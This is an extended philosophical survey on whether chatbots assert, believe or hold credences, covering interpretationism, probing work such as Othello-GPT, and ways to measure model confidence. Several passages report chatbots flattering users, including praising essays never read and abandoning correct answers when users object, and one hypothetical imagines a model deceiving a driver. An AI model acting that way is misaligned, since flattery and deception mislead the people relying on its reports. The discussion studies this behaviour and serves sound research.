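The other requirement is that the agents who deal with the entity can *sanction* it. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and Butlin and Viebahn think these norms apply only to speakers whom others can hold to them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report three conditions for sanctioning a speaker. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A chatbot meets the first condition, because users can keep track of how reliable it is. It may also meet the second, because post-training shapes a model through people's judgments of how credible its answers are. But losing credibility could be bad for a chatbot only if it had interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests it would probably have to be conscious, or care about something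 in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that either is true of current chatbots.

One defence of the condition about interests uses an imaginary thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility and it responds to their complaints, yet it does not seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees. The example shows that assertion requires more than this, but not that it requires interests, because the thermometer also cannot explain a reading, defend it against an objection or take it back. Chatbots do all of these things, though imperfectly.

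Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots belong somewhere between a thermometer and an adult speaker. They compare chatbots to a toddler who is asked what she did today and says "zoo!" She may only partly understand the word and has no real reputation to lose, but she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. They call this *proto-assertion*. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that a person cannot partly promise or partly assert something, just as a person cannot half appoint a treasurer. The toddler case makes this objection hard to accept, because it implies that she goes from asserting nothing to asserting fully at a single point in her development.

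A chatbot's sentence may be someone else's assertion. Philip Nickel imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make such *proxy assertions*, but they distinguish two kinds. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys that person's assertion. A spokesman who is free to choose his words makes his own assertion about what his employer believes, so he must meet all the requirements for assertion. If a highways department sets up a chatbot to read out inspection results, "The bridge is safe" can express the department's judgment. This explanation does not cover the driver's general-purpose assistant, because no person has judged that her bridge is safe or agreed in advance to stand behind whatever the assistant says.

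Defenders of chatbot assertion could also concede that chatbots don't assert, but maintain that their outputs pass on information as assertions do. When an airport loudspeaker announces a new gate, passengers seem to learn about it in the same way whether an employee or a computer produced the announcement. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, calls such outputs *quasi-assertions*, which don't require belief, decision or intention. He presents this as his opponents' best fallback and then argues against it.

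On Almotahari's account, a speaker in the central cases of human testimony has *discursive respect*, which means she gives proper weight to what her hearer wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. The hearer then owes her the same, since otherwise he would benefit from her cooperation without doing his share. If models had discursive respect, users would owe it to them in return. Almotahari thinks users do not owe them this, so he concludes that models lack it. Quasi-assertions then either depend on cooperation, which models cannot offer, or pass on knowledge in some other way, perhaps as a reliable clock does.

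The argument is valid, but its premise about obligation is no more certain than its conclusion. Someone who is unsure whether a model gives weight to the user's goals should be just as unsure whether users owe it anything. One could also hold that discursive respect creates obligations only towards beings whose interests matter morally, in which case a model could have the disposition without being owed anything.

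### Conversation as a game

Mallory accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and asks how people can learn from them. He answers with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, which was developed for fiction. A proposition is *fictional* if players of a certain game should imagine it, as children imagine that the floor is lava. A *prop* is a real object whose features determine what the players should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, whatever the banana's grower intended. Similarly, cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story could entertain a reader, although nobody wrote them.

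On this view, a user who talks to a chatbot imagines that someone is talking to her, using the text as a prop. Mallory applies the idea to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him write the program but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded, but Mallory suggests that the secretary was imagining a listener while knowing that there was none.

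Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. A traveller who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. The driver can likewise imagine that an expert has told her the bridge is safe, and learn something about the bridge if the text is reliable on such matters. The imagined expert believes that the bridge is safe only within the make-believe, which doesn't require anyone to actually believe anything.

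This view explains well how someone can enjoy a conversation with a program without being mistaken about it. It is less convincing when applied to a driver who wants to know whether to cross and does not seem to be imagining anyone. Mallory also sees no deep difference in linguistic ability between a chatbot and a calculator, only that the chatbot is a better prop. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot is closer to a human speaker in substance as well as appearance. Whether they are right depends on what happens inside the system, which a theory about its users cannot settle.

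In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) treats the chatbot, rather than the user, as the one playing a game. He adopts a deliberately generous theory of mind, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent is the only practical way to predict its behavior in detail. A chess computer qualifies, since its opponent has to consider what it wants to capture. Chatbots seem to qualify too. When Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, it said that he married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Anyone who understood the first answer could have predicted the second, though nobody could have calculated it from the model's billions of parameters.

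Yet Frankish concludes that, even on this generous theory, models have few mental states and perform only one kind of intentional action, making moves in a game of conversation. On this account, the model wants to give a suitable reply and has beliefs about which replies are suitable, but it does not want to inform the driver. The answer she receives would then resemble a move by the chess computer, which is aimed at winning and not at informing anyone.

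It is hard to say why the model should have beliefs only about the game. Frankish's rule of parsimony is that an interpreter should not attribute beliefs more specific than the predictions need. A thermostat, for instance, has no beliefs about rooms or boilers, because it cannot tell them apart from other things. But to predict that a chatbot will say Balzac was not in Rome, an interpreter has to use the fact that a man cannot be in Ukraine and Rome at once. A belief about "suitable replies" gives the same prediction only if a reply's suitability depends partly on the facts about Balzac. For factual questions, the two interpretations will often predict the same answers. Their predictions differ when a false answer would please the user more, or when a model has to act on a fact instead of stating it.

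### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to language models. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, a process aimed at producing text that looks right generates both true and false sentences.

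Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish *hard* bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims, from *soft* bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They leave open whether ChatGPT has intentions, but they are confident that its output is at least soft bullshit.

Guinzburg's conversation fits the charge well, since ChatGPT praised essays it had not retrieved. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence of a wider pattern from Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots praise work more when the user has a stake in it and often abandon correct answers when the user objects. Such behaviour suggests that pleasing the user sometimes influences the output more than accuracy does. But this tendency varies with training, so it cannot support a claim about every sentence from every model. Rewarding correct answers during training makes truth one of the things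 that determine the output, which is why Butlin and Viebahn treat models trained this way differently from others.

"Indifference" is also ambiguous. A dice-rolling machine takes no account of truth because it has no concerns at all, whereas a careless salesman has aims but doesn't care whether what he says is true. If models are like the machine, calling their output bullshit adds little to the claim that it expresses no attitude. If they are like the salesman, they have aims and presumably beliefs as well. The salesman may even believe that the car he is selling is reliable, although his saying so is poor evidence of that belief because he would have said it anyway.

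### Belief without assertion

The point about the salesman applies more widely. A dog that runs to its bowl presumably believes there is food in it, but asserts nothing. Mallory says that one can think parrots' brains represent things without thinking their speech has content, and that none of his arguments against meaning rules out representations in neural networks. The requirements for assertion don't rule them out either. Reputation, interests and respect for a hearer all concern a speaker's relations with other people, and a system could represent the bridge as safe without having any of them.

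Denying that models have beliefs takes a different kind of argument. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two such arguments in *Deflating Deflationism*. One is that a model that understood arithmetic should do well on every arithmetic test, so if it passes one test and fails a slightly different one, this suggests that it never understood. They reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People also make odd mistakes. Many who know that the Ark was Noah's still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

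The other argument, from origins, is that if we can explain a model's humanlike sentences by its training, without mentioning beliefs, they give us less reason to attribute any to it. Grzankowski and colleagues say that neither argument is decisive and that both tend to be circular. They propose that people may attribute beliefs to models by default, because belief requires relatively little, but should be more careful about consciousness. They compare a model to a lifelong pen-pal, whom we would credit with a mind without ever having met. The argument from origins weakens this comparison more than they allow. The pen-pal did not learn to write by predicting millions of other people's letters, and a system that did might sound as if it had a stable view of the world whether or not it had one. This is a reason to look for evidence beyond conversation, though not evidence that models lack beliefs.

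A sentence can also reveal a belief without asserting it. Someone who mutters "the bridge is out" in her sleep isn't asserting anything, but if her belief about the bridge caused the words, a listener has learned what she believes. The corresponding question for a model is whether some internal state that tracks the facts helps cause the sentence. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted the activations of two of Meta's LLaMA models along directions that their truth probes had identified. The shifts made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

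## The view that models assert what they believe

The case that models believe what they say draws on both what happens inside them and what they do. If researchers can make a model call a statement true or false by shifting an internal state one way or the other, that state looks a lot like a belief. But many philosophers think we can know what someone believes without finding such a state. Someone who watches a neighbour drive across a bridge every morning can tell that he believes it is safe. The case is strongest for plain factual answers in a model's default voice, when nobody has asked it to pretend.

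### Belief as the best explanation of conduct

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. The interpreter assumes that the system is broadly rational, meaning that it does what would achieve its aims if its beliefs were true, and then looks for the beliefs and aims that best fit its behavior. Suppose a model tells the driver that the bridge is safe, sends her across it on the way to the hospital, assumes she can cross it when estimating her arrival time, and disagrees with a passenger who says the bridge has collapsed. This behavior makes sense if the model believes that the bridge is safe and wants to get her to the hospital.

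The same advice would fit a model that believed the bridge was unsafe and wanted her to end up in the river. An interpreter can rule this out only by looking at more of the model's conduct. A model with that aim would probably not have warned her about ice on the next road. On this view, no single sentence shows what a model believes, because its beliefs and aims together have to fit the whole pattern of its conduct.

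Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that interpretationism would also solve a puzzle for people who think that models only pass on what humans have written, as a printing press does. The puzzle is that models sometimes use new names to refer to new things, which is easier to explain if they have beliefs and intentions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, very simple creatures can have attitudes without being conscious or intelligent.

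The low bar makes it easier to credit models with beliefs, but it does not settle what those beliefs are about. Frankish started from a similarly generous theory and credited chatbots only with beliefs about which replies are suitable. A model's answers can also change with the wording of the question, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report as a challenge to the idea that models have stable beliefs. If a model calls the bridge safe when the driver sounds cheerful and unsafe when she sounds worried, no single belief explains both answers. An interpreter could credit the model with a different belief in each conversation, but these beliefs would then predict little about the next one.

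### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A *dispositionalist* holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it typically would. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this tends to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. These tendencies hold only when nothing interferes. For example, she may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert is just being disposed to behave, think and feel in certain ways, so an alien with a completely different brain could be one too.

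His main argument is that when people ask what someone believes, they care about these dispositions. The driver wants to know whether her neighbour would cross the bridge, what he would conclude from its safety and whether he would be surprised if it fell. She cares how his brain stores the information only because that storage supports these dispositions.

The theory is harder to apply to models because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences, such as surprise, among the relevant dispositions. On his account, an entity with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer, and he expects people to keep disagreeing about whether AI systems have any. He also notes that if belief requires dispositions to move and act in the physical world, a model limited to text could not have beliefs, though a robot might.

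Schwitzgebel therefore introduces a substitute, *belief\**, which requires the behavior and inferences typical of belief but no experiences. A model has the belief\* that the bridge is safe if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on it when answering related questions, and rarely denies it or anything that plainly follows from it. Even some earlier models met these conditions for well-known facts. When a user suggested to GPT-4 that Nice was the capital of France, it disagreed, and it used the correct answer to recommend sights for someone who wanted to avoid the capital. Schwitzgebel thinks people will find the term so convenient that they will forget the asterisk and just say "belief".

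The driver can use belief\* to predict the model's advice without settling whether the model is conscious, and that is most of what she wants from the word "belief". It also gives researchers something definite to test. A model that says "The bridge is safe" but plans every route around it, with no other reason to avoid it, would have at most part of the pattern.

### Belief as an internal representation

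*Representationalists* think that a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps produce behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on such states from different theories of representation, and argue that language models meet all of them. First, a state that represents a bridge as safe should carry information about the bridge. Second, changing the state should change what the model says. Third, the state should take part in sensible reasoning, so that representing the bridge as closed leads to the conclusion that a driver needs another road. Fourth, relations among the states should mirror relations among the things they represent, as a model's states for colors resemble one another in roughly the way the colors do. Fifth, the states should result from a process that selects them, such as training or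 evolution.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5" and "D6", with no description of the rules or the board. Probes could nevertheless read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner describe later work in which researchers altered the activations to flip the color of a square. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Although it was trained only to predict the next move, the model had built a map of the board and was using it to make its predictions.

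The map may be less orderly than this suggests. Millière and Buckner cite further work in which Othello-GPT seemed to rely on many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than one consistent method for working out the board. They also find no evidence that it uses the map to play out several moves in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein say that belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as representation, and that whether a chatbot has such dispositions depends on whether its outputs are steady enough for its goals to explain them. They consider the way models play games suggestive but not decisive evidence of such goals.

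### From correct answers to knowledge

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the question is much easier than this. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands a question such as what the capital of France is, and answers it correctly. They then argue that a system that reliably answers many questions about a subject correctly has knowledge of that subject, and that whatever has knowledge also has beliefs. They add that answering is an action, that actions have intentions behind them, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a network of attitudes, including beliefs, and that nobody needs to examine its activations to find this out.

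They anticipate the objection that ChatGPT is only a system for predicting text, and reply that this does not rule out its having a mind, just as being made of dyed linen and cotton does not make a hundred-dollar bill worthless. They add that strange mistakes do not show the absence of a mind, since small children make them too.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reject a shorter argument of the same kind. The argument is that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it, so models have beliefs. They object that people can learn from something that knows nothing. A dictionary contains information about words without knowing what they mean, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, though the snow knows nothing about animals.

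Cappelen and Dever can partly reply that snow does not answer questions or correct itself when someone objects. But this reply depends on what "answering" means. If it only means producing the right words, a telephone service that plays a recording of a shop's opening time also answers, and it has no beliefs about the shop. If it means replying with understanding, then anyone who says that models answer questions is already assuming much of what a sceptic doubts. Cappelen and Dever respond that we rely on this kind of observation when we credit other people with minds. That is a good reason to take the observation seriously, though Grzankowski and colleagues treat this everyday practice only as a default that other evidence can overturn.

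### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for that evidence inside the model. Researchers can offer people bets and see which ones they take, but a model cannot collect winnings and may not care about them. However, researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal state that plays the role of belief. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

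*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Researchers would test this with settled facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in California, because they may not know whether the driver's own bridge is safe. A state that marked such statements correctly would satisfy the criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model that had read only forged inspection reports could reasonably think a dangerous bridge was safe. They chose truth because it is easier to check and because true beliefs help to explain why a model succeeds at its tasks.

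*Coherence* can be tested even on the driver's bridge, whatever the bridge's condition. A state that marks "The bridge is safe" as true should mark "The bridge is not safe" as false. It should treat "The bridge is north of the tunnel" and "The tunnel is south of the bridge" alike, and it should extend to compound sentences such as "The bridge is safe and the tunnel is open". If a state fails this test, the reason may be hard to establish. Hofweber and colleagues point out that training text contradicts itself, so an inconsistent model may have learned its text well. To check whether this explains the failure, researchers would have to control how consistent the training text was.

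*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects. If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on bridges and medicines, researchers can use it where they do not already know the answers. If truth about bridges and truth about medicines lie along different directions in the activations, a probe trained on medicines won't work on bridges. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence of this problem, since the direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" could differ from the direction for their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researchers' benefit, since a model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be hard to measure.

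*Use* requires the model's output to depend on the state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that normally recommends an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain. Researchers then shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and it recommends a newspaper instead. The equivalent test for the bridge would be to shift "The bridge is safe" towards false and see whether a route planner reroutes its trucks. If the trucks keep crossing, the probe has found information that the model stores but does not use for this purpose.

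A finding that a model uses a belief can still be hard to interpret, because how the model uses it depends on its aims. A model that aimed to deceive the driver would also do better with true beliefs about the bridge, but it would say the opposite of what those beliefs implied.

### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different doubt. They argue that even if a model's internal states represent the world, they are beliefs only if truth is their *standard of correctness*, meaning what they are supposed to achieve. For example, someone who falsely believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it has not.

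A state's standard of correctness depends on its function, not only on what usually causes it. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that usually occurs when a fly is near but sometimes when a bee is. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. It can mistake a bee for a fly only if its function is to detect flies, perhaps because evolution selected it for helping frogs catch them.

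Butlin and Viebahn held that the outputs of a model with only pre-training have the function of being probable. Hofweber and colleagues argue similarly that the function of its internal states is to help predict text. Suppose every newspaper in the training data calls an unsafe bridge safe. A state that represents the bridge as safe will help the model predict newspaper text. The representation is false, but it performs its function. A false belief would be defective simply for being false, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the state is not a belief. The states in a detailed model of the world would not be beliefs either, because they too only have to be useful for predicting text.

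Further training can change this. If people rate answers partly for truthfulness, training selects internal states because they contribute to true answers, and truth can become part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think a model could also acquire this aim through a camera that kept its states responsive to its surroundings, or through training text chosen because it was true, rather than text that merely happened to be. They conclude that models with only ordinary pre-training generally lack beliefs, while models with one of these kinds of training might well have them.

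On this account, two models could give the driver the same answer, and only the one with the right training would be expressing a belief. Schwitzgebel would reject that result if the two models had the same dispositions, because he thinks a believer's history does not matter in itself. The kind of post-training also matters on this account. Raters may reward answers for being concise, elegant or pleasant as well as true, and a model trained only to please would not acquire beliefs this way. Hofweber and colleagues add that raters can reward only what they think is true. Millière and Buckner describe a related argument by Mollo and Millière, on which training for factual accuracy gives internal states the function of representing the world, even in a model with no camera or body.

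The claim about pre-training is less secure than the claim that training for truth can produce beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. If the standard for a state came only from what the original process rewarded, a false belief that helped our ancestors raise more children would have met that standard, even though it was mistaken. One can reply that human beliefs have a more immediate function, which is to track the surroundings so that people can survive. But then the internal states of a text predictor might have a similar function, which is to track the world so that the model can predict what people write about it.

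### Representing without believing

To follow its instructions, the delivery planner has to represent the bridge as having passed inspection, and it may rely on that representation in every route it proposes. But it doesn't have to believe that the bridge passed, just as a student who begins a proof with "Suppose there is a largest prime number" doesn't have to believe that there is one.

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, as they stand, could be met by a state that marks sentences as true in whatever situation the text describes. The state would be accurate on ordinary test statements, because most factual questions are about the real world. It would be coherent, because supposing something commits a reasoner to its consequences just as believing it does. It could also work the same way across different subjects, such as bridges and medicines, and the model could use it to choose its words.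 Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point when they list truth in some particular possible world among the properties that would pass a test of coherence. Tests on settled facts will not distinguish this state from belief if every question is about the actual world.

Training for truthfulness does not remove the problem either. "If the bridge passed its inspection, the northern route is the fastest" can be a true and useful answer, and a model produces it by using a representation of something it has only been told to assume. Training that rewards such answers therefore also favours states whose function is to represent an assumption, and those states are no more defective for being false than the student's supposition is.

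A planner's actions within a single task can't show whether it believes a premise or only supposes it, because it acts on the premise either way until the task ends. A better test would tell the model to plan deliveries as if a bridge known to have collapsed were still standing, then look for two states at once. If one state represented the bridge as standing for the plan while another still represented it as collapsed, the second would be a much better candidate for belief. That second state should also determine the model's answer when the driver interrupts to ask whether she can really cross. If researchers found only one state, and it followed the instruction, they would have less reason to speak of belief. Probe results from models playing roles are directly relevant to this question.

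### What the belief reading predicts

If a model's statement "The bridge is safe" expresses a belief, the model should withdraw it after a credible report of a crack and revise whatever depended on it, including the route and the arrival time. If the model is only told to assume that there is no crack, it should change the plan but not its answer to a sincere question about the bridge. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that rules for revising beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. This is less of an obstacle for an assistant that can open an inspection report, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs for the length of a conversation. When the next driver asks, the model may again say that the bridge is safe, because its weights have not changed. This is easy to explain if each instance has its own beliefs, since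 the second instance never received the report. It is hard to say that the model ever learned of the crack if its beliefs belong to the weights.

Raising the stakes, for example by sending a school bus across a bridge instead of a van, should affect a model's advice more than its factual answer. At ordinary stakes, a model that asserts the bridge is safe should also let traffic cross when the decision is its own. Researchers can check this by testing models' decisions. The Minimal Assent Connection, Hofweber and colleagues' measure of how strongly a model believes something, would not reveal a mismatch between assertion and decision, because it considers only how the model answers questions.

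A change of role should alter what a model says more than what it believes. Schwitzgebel treats preparing for a part as a circumstance that can mask a person's usual dispositions without removing the belief behind them. The same may be true of a model that speaks as a loyal resident. But masking is easy to invoke, and it explains a false statement only if the usual dispositions return when the role no longer applies. For example, a model might read a credible report of a serious crack in the bridge before it takes on the resident's voice, then keep saying in that voice that the bridge is safe. If it believes the report, it should tell the driver to take another road once she ends the role-play and asks whether to send the school bus across.

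## The view that assertions report degrees of belief

A report of a small crack may make a person less sure that a bridge is safe without persuading them that it is unsafe. On the credence reading, a model's statement "The bridge is safe" expresses a degree of belief, and the model makes the statement without a hedge when that degree is high enough. This reading seems natural for systems that compute probabilities at every step, although those are probabilities of words rather than of claims about the bridge. Its defenders have to explain how a degree of belief between 0 and 1 becomes a plain statement, and how to find that degree in a model.

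### Belief as high credence

The simplest explanation is the *Lockean thesis*, which takes its name from John Locke. It holds that to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold *t*:

$$B(p) \iff cr(p) \geq t$$

If the threshold is 0.99, a driver believes the bridge is safe at a credence of 0.995 but not at 0.95. The threshold may vary with the situation, and a defender of weak assertion could set it below one half.

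A lottery poses a problem for the thesis. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A sensible person has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose. This is above the threshold of 0.99, so she believes that it will lose, and she believes the same about every other ticket. If she can combine these beliefs, she also believes that all 1,000 tickets will lose, yet she is certain that one will win. Her credence that *k* particular tickets will all lose is 1 − *k*/1000. For ten tickets this is 0.99, which still meets the threshold, but an eleventh lowers it to 0.989, which is too low for belief.

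Raising the threshold to 0.9999 does not help, because a lottery with 10,000 tickets creates the same problem. A threshold of 1 would solve it, but then people would believe almost nothing. Some philosophers instead deny that a rational person must believe whatever follows from her beliefs taken together. This is a drawback, because people combine beliefs all the time. A driver who believes that the bridge is safe and that the tunnel is open will conclude that she has two ways across the river.

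Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, proposes that a belief needs a credence that is *stably* high. Let *W* be the strongest proposition a person believes, the one that sums up all her beliefs. Her credence in *W* has to stay above one half whatever she learns, as long as what she learns is compatible with *W*:

$$P(W \mid E) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } E \text{ compatible with } W \text{ where } P(E) > 0$$

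The belief that ticket 1 will lose fails this test because her credence would drop from 0.999 to 0.5 if she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The belief that a bridge is safe can pass with a lower credence. Suppose a driver gives 0.90 to the bridge being sound, 0.07 to its being worn but safe, and 0.03 to its being unsafe. The worst news compatible with the bridge being safe is that it is not sound. This would lower her credence in its safety from 0.97 to 0.07/0.10, or 0.70, which is still above one half.

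Stability depends on which possibilities a person distinguishes. If the lottery player considers only "ticket 1 wins" and "some other ticket wins", her belief that ticket 1 will lose becomes stable. Finer distinctions can make a belief unstable. Suppose the driver divides the 0.97 equally among 100 degrees of wear at which the bridge would still hold, so that each gets 0.0097. Learning that the bridge either has the 37th degree of wear or is unsafe would reduce her credence in its safety to 0.0097/0.0397, or about 0.24, and she could no longer believe that it is safe. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* objects that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and this case illustrates the objection.

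Sarah Moss explains the lottery by comparing belief to loose speech. On her account, to believe something is, loosely speaking, to be certain of it. A carpenter can call a board of 99.9 centimetres a metre long because the difference does not matter for a shelf, but 1,000 such boards end to end fall a metre short of a kilometre. Similarly, the lottery player can ignore the small chance that ticket 1 will win, but if she ignores all 1,000 chances at once, she ignores the winning ticket. The account also explains why someone who calls a bridge safe for her van may hesitate to say the same when a school bus has to cross. Her credence is the same, but it is no longer close enough to certainty for the purpose.

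Other philosophers think that belief is a separate state from high credence. A juror may be 99.5% confident on the second day of a trial that the defendant is guilty, yet put off believing it until she has heard the closing arguments. On this view, believing something involves treating the question as settled, which high credence alone does not guarantee. Measuring a model's credence is enough if belief is just high credence, but if belief involves treating a question as settled, researchers should also check whether an assistant that calls a bridge safe stops looking for further inspection reports.

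### "Safe" and "probably safe"

One could treat "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is probably safe" as expressing the same attitude at different levels. The first would express a credence of at least 0.99 that the bridge is safe, and the second would express a credence above 0.5. The word "probably" would signal the lower level, as a hesitant tone of voice can.

But "probably", unlike a tone of voice, seems to contribute to the content of a sentence. Someone who says "If the bridge is probably safe, we should keep the road open" has not said how confident she is that the bridge is safe. A sentence hedged with "probably" might therefore express an outright belief about a chance, but chances and credences can differ, as Hofweber and colleagues point out. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. The chance of heads is 1 or 0, but someone who does not know which coin it is should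 have a credence of 0.5 in heads. A driver who calls a bridge "probably safe" is often in a similar position, since she may think that the chance of its holding is either 1 or 0 and not know which.

Moss proposes that the content itself is probabilistic. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of her work, contrasts two ways of understanding "the probability that *p* is 0.6". It could have the simple content *p*, with a degree of belief of 0.6 attached, or it could have a complex content that combines the two. Moss takes the second option and identifies the content with a set of probability functions:

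$$\{\mu : \mu(p) = 0.6\}$$

"Probably *p*" would similarly correspond to the functions that give *p* more than 0.5. Easwaran (2018), reviewing Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that such contents replace propositions as the objects of belief, assertion and knowledge. On this view, "safe" and "probably safe" express the same attitude towards different contents. This view fits the way people disagree. A neighbour who answers "No, it probably isn't" is not accusing the driver of misdescribing her own mind.

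When a model writes "probably", either account could be right, or the word could be a habit of style. People who rate answers may prefer modest ones, and training on their ratings would then make hedges more common in all answers. Hedges are informative about credence only if they become rarer as the evidence gets stronger.

### Three numbers for one question

Keeling and Street describe three common ways of measuring a model's credence. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read off the probability it assigns to an answer such as "Yes".

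In an invented case, a researcher asks a model whether the Mill Lane bridge is safe for a van. For the first word of the answer, the network assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.15 to "No", 0.10 each to "Absolutely" and "Probably", and 0.05 to "Sorry". When she asks the model how confident it is, its reply is 95%. When she asks the original question 100 times under common settings, 91 answers are affirmative.

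| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | $c = r$, where *r* is the number the model states | 0.95 |
| Agreement across samples | $c = k/n$, where *k* of *n* answers affirm *p* | 0.91 |
| Token probability | $c = P(\text{Yes} \mid q)$, where *q* is the question | 0.60 |

The figures for samples and tokens differ partly because of a setting called *temperature*, which the user controls. The system divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature *T* before converting the scores into probabilities:

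$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the network's probabilities are unchanged, and about 70 of 100 answers would be "Yes" or "Absolutely". A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the affirmative share to (0.36 + 0.01)/0.405, or about 91%. Another setting, *top-p*, restricts sampling to the smallest set of likely words whose total probability exceeds a chosen value. If that value is 0.5, "Yes" is the only word left, and all 100 answers agree. The researcher can therefore move the model's apparent credence from 0.70 to 1 without changing anything the model has learned.

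Keeling and Street think that this distortion can be avoided by using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and letting the system sample from its whole vocabulary. Even then, they find no good explanation of why the distribution of answers should match a credence. People's answers often would not match theirs. A woman whose credence is 0.8 that a bridge is safe, and who has to answer yes or no, will say "yes" every time because that is her best answer, rather than saying "no" one time in five.

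Stated probabilities have a related weakness because the number is itself randomly sampled, so the same model might output 95% on one run and 85% on the next. Keeling and Street suggest that a cluster of reports between 93% and 97% would be better evidence than a single report, though this again assumes that the spread of answers reveals a credence.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues try to get a credence from token probabilities with what they call the *Minimal Assent Connection*, or MAC. A model minimally assents to *p* if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" after the question "Is it the case that *p*?" The probability of "yes" alone would be too low as a measure of credence, because a model can also assent with "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all such answers:

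$$as(p) = P(a_1 \mid q) + P(a_2 \mid q) + \dots + P(a_n \mid q)$$

Here *q* is the question about *p*, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the answers that count as assent. For an answer of several tokens, the probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it. A second sum, *ds(p)*, does the same for answers that count as dissent, such as "no" and "never". Some probability also goes to evasions, like "As an AI language model, I cannot address this". To keep these from lowering the credence, MAC compares assent only with dissent:

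$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

In the Mill Lane example, assent has a probability of 0.70 and dissent 0.15, so the credence is 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Hofweber and colleagues also allow a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The method applies to any proposition and needs no change to the model. They considered forcing the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but doing so would change either the model or the text it has to continue.

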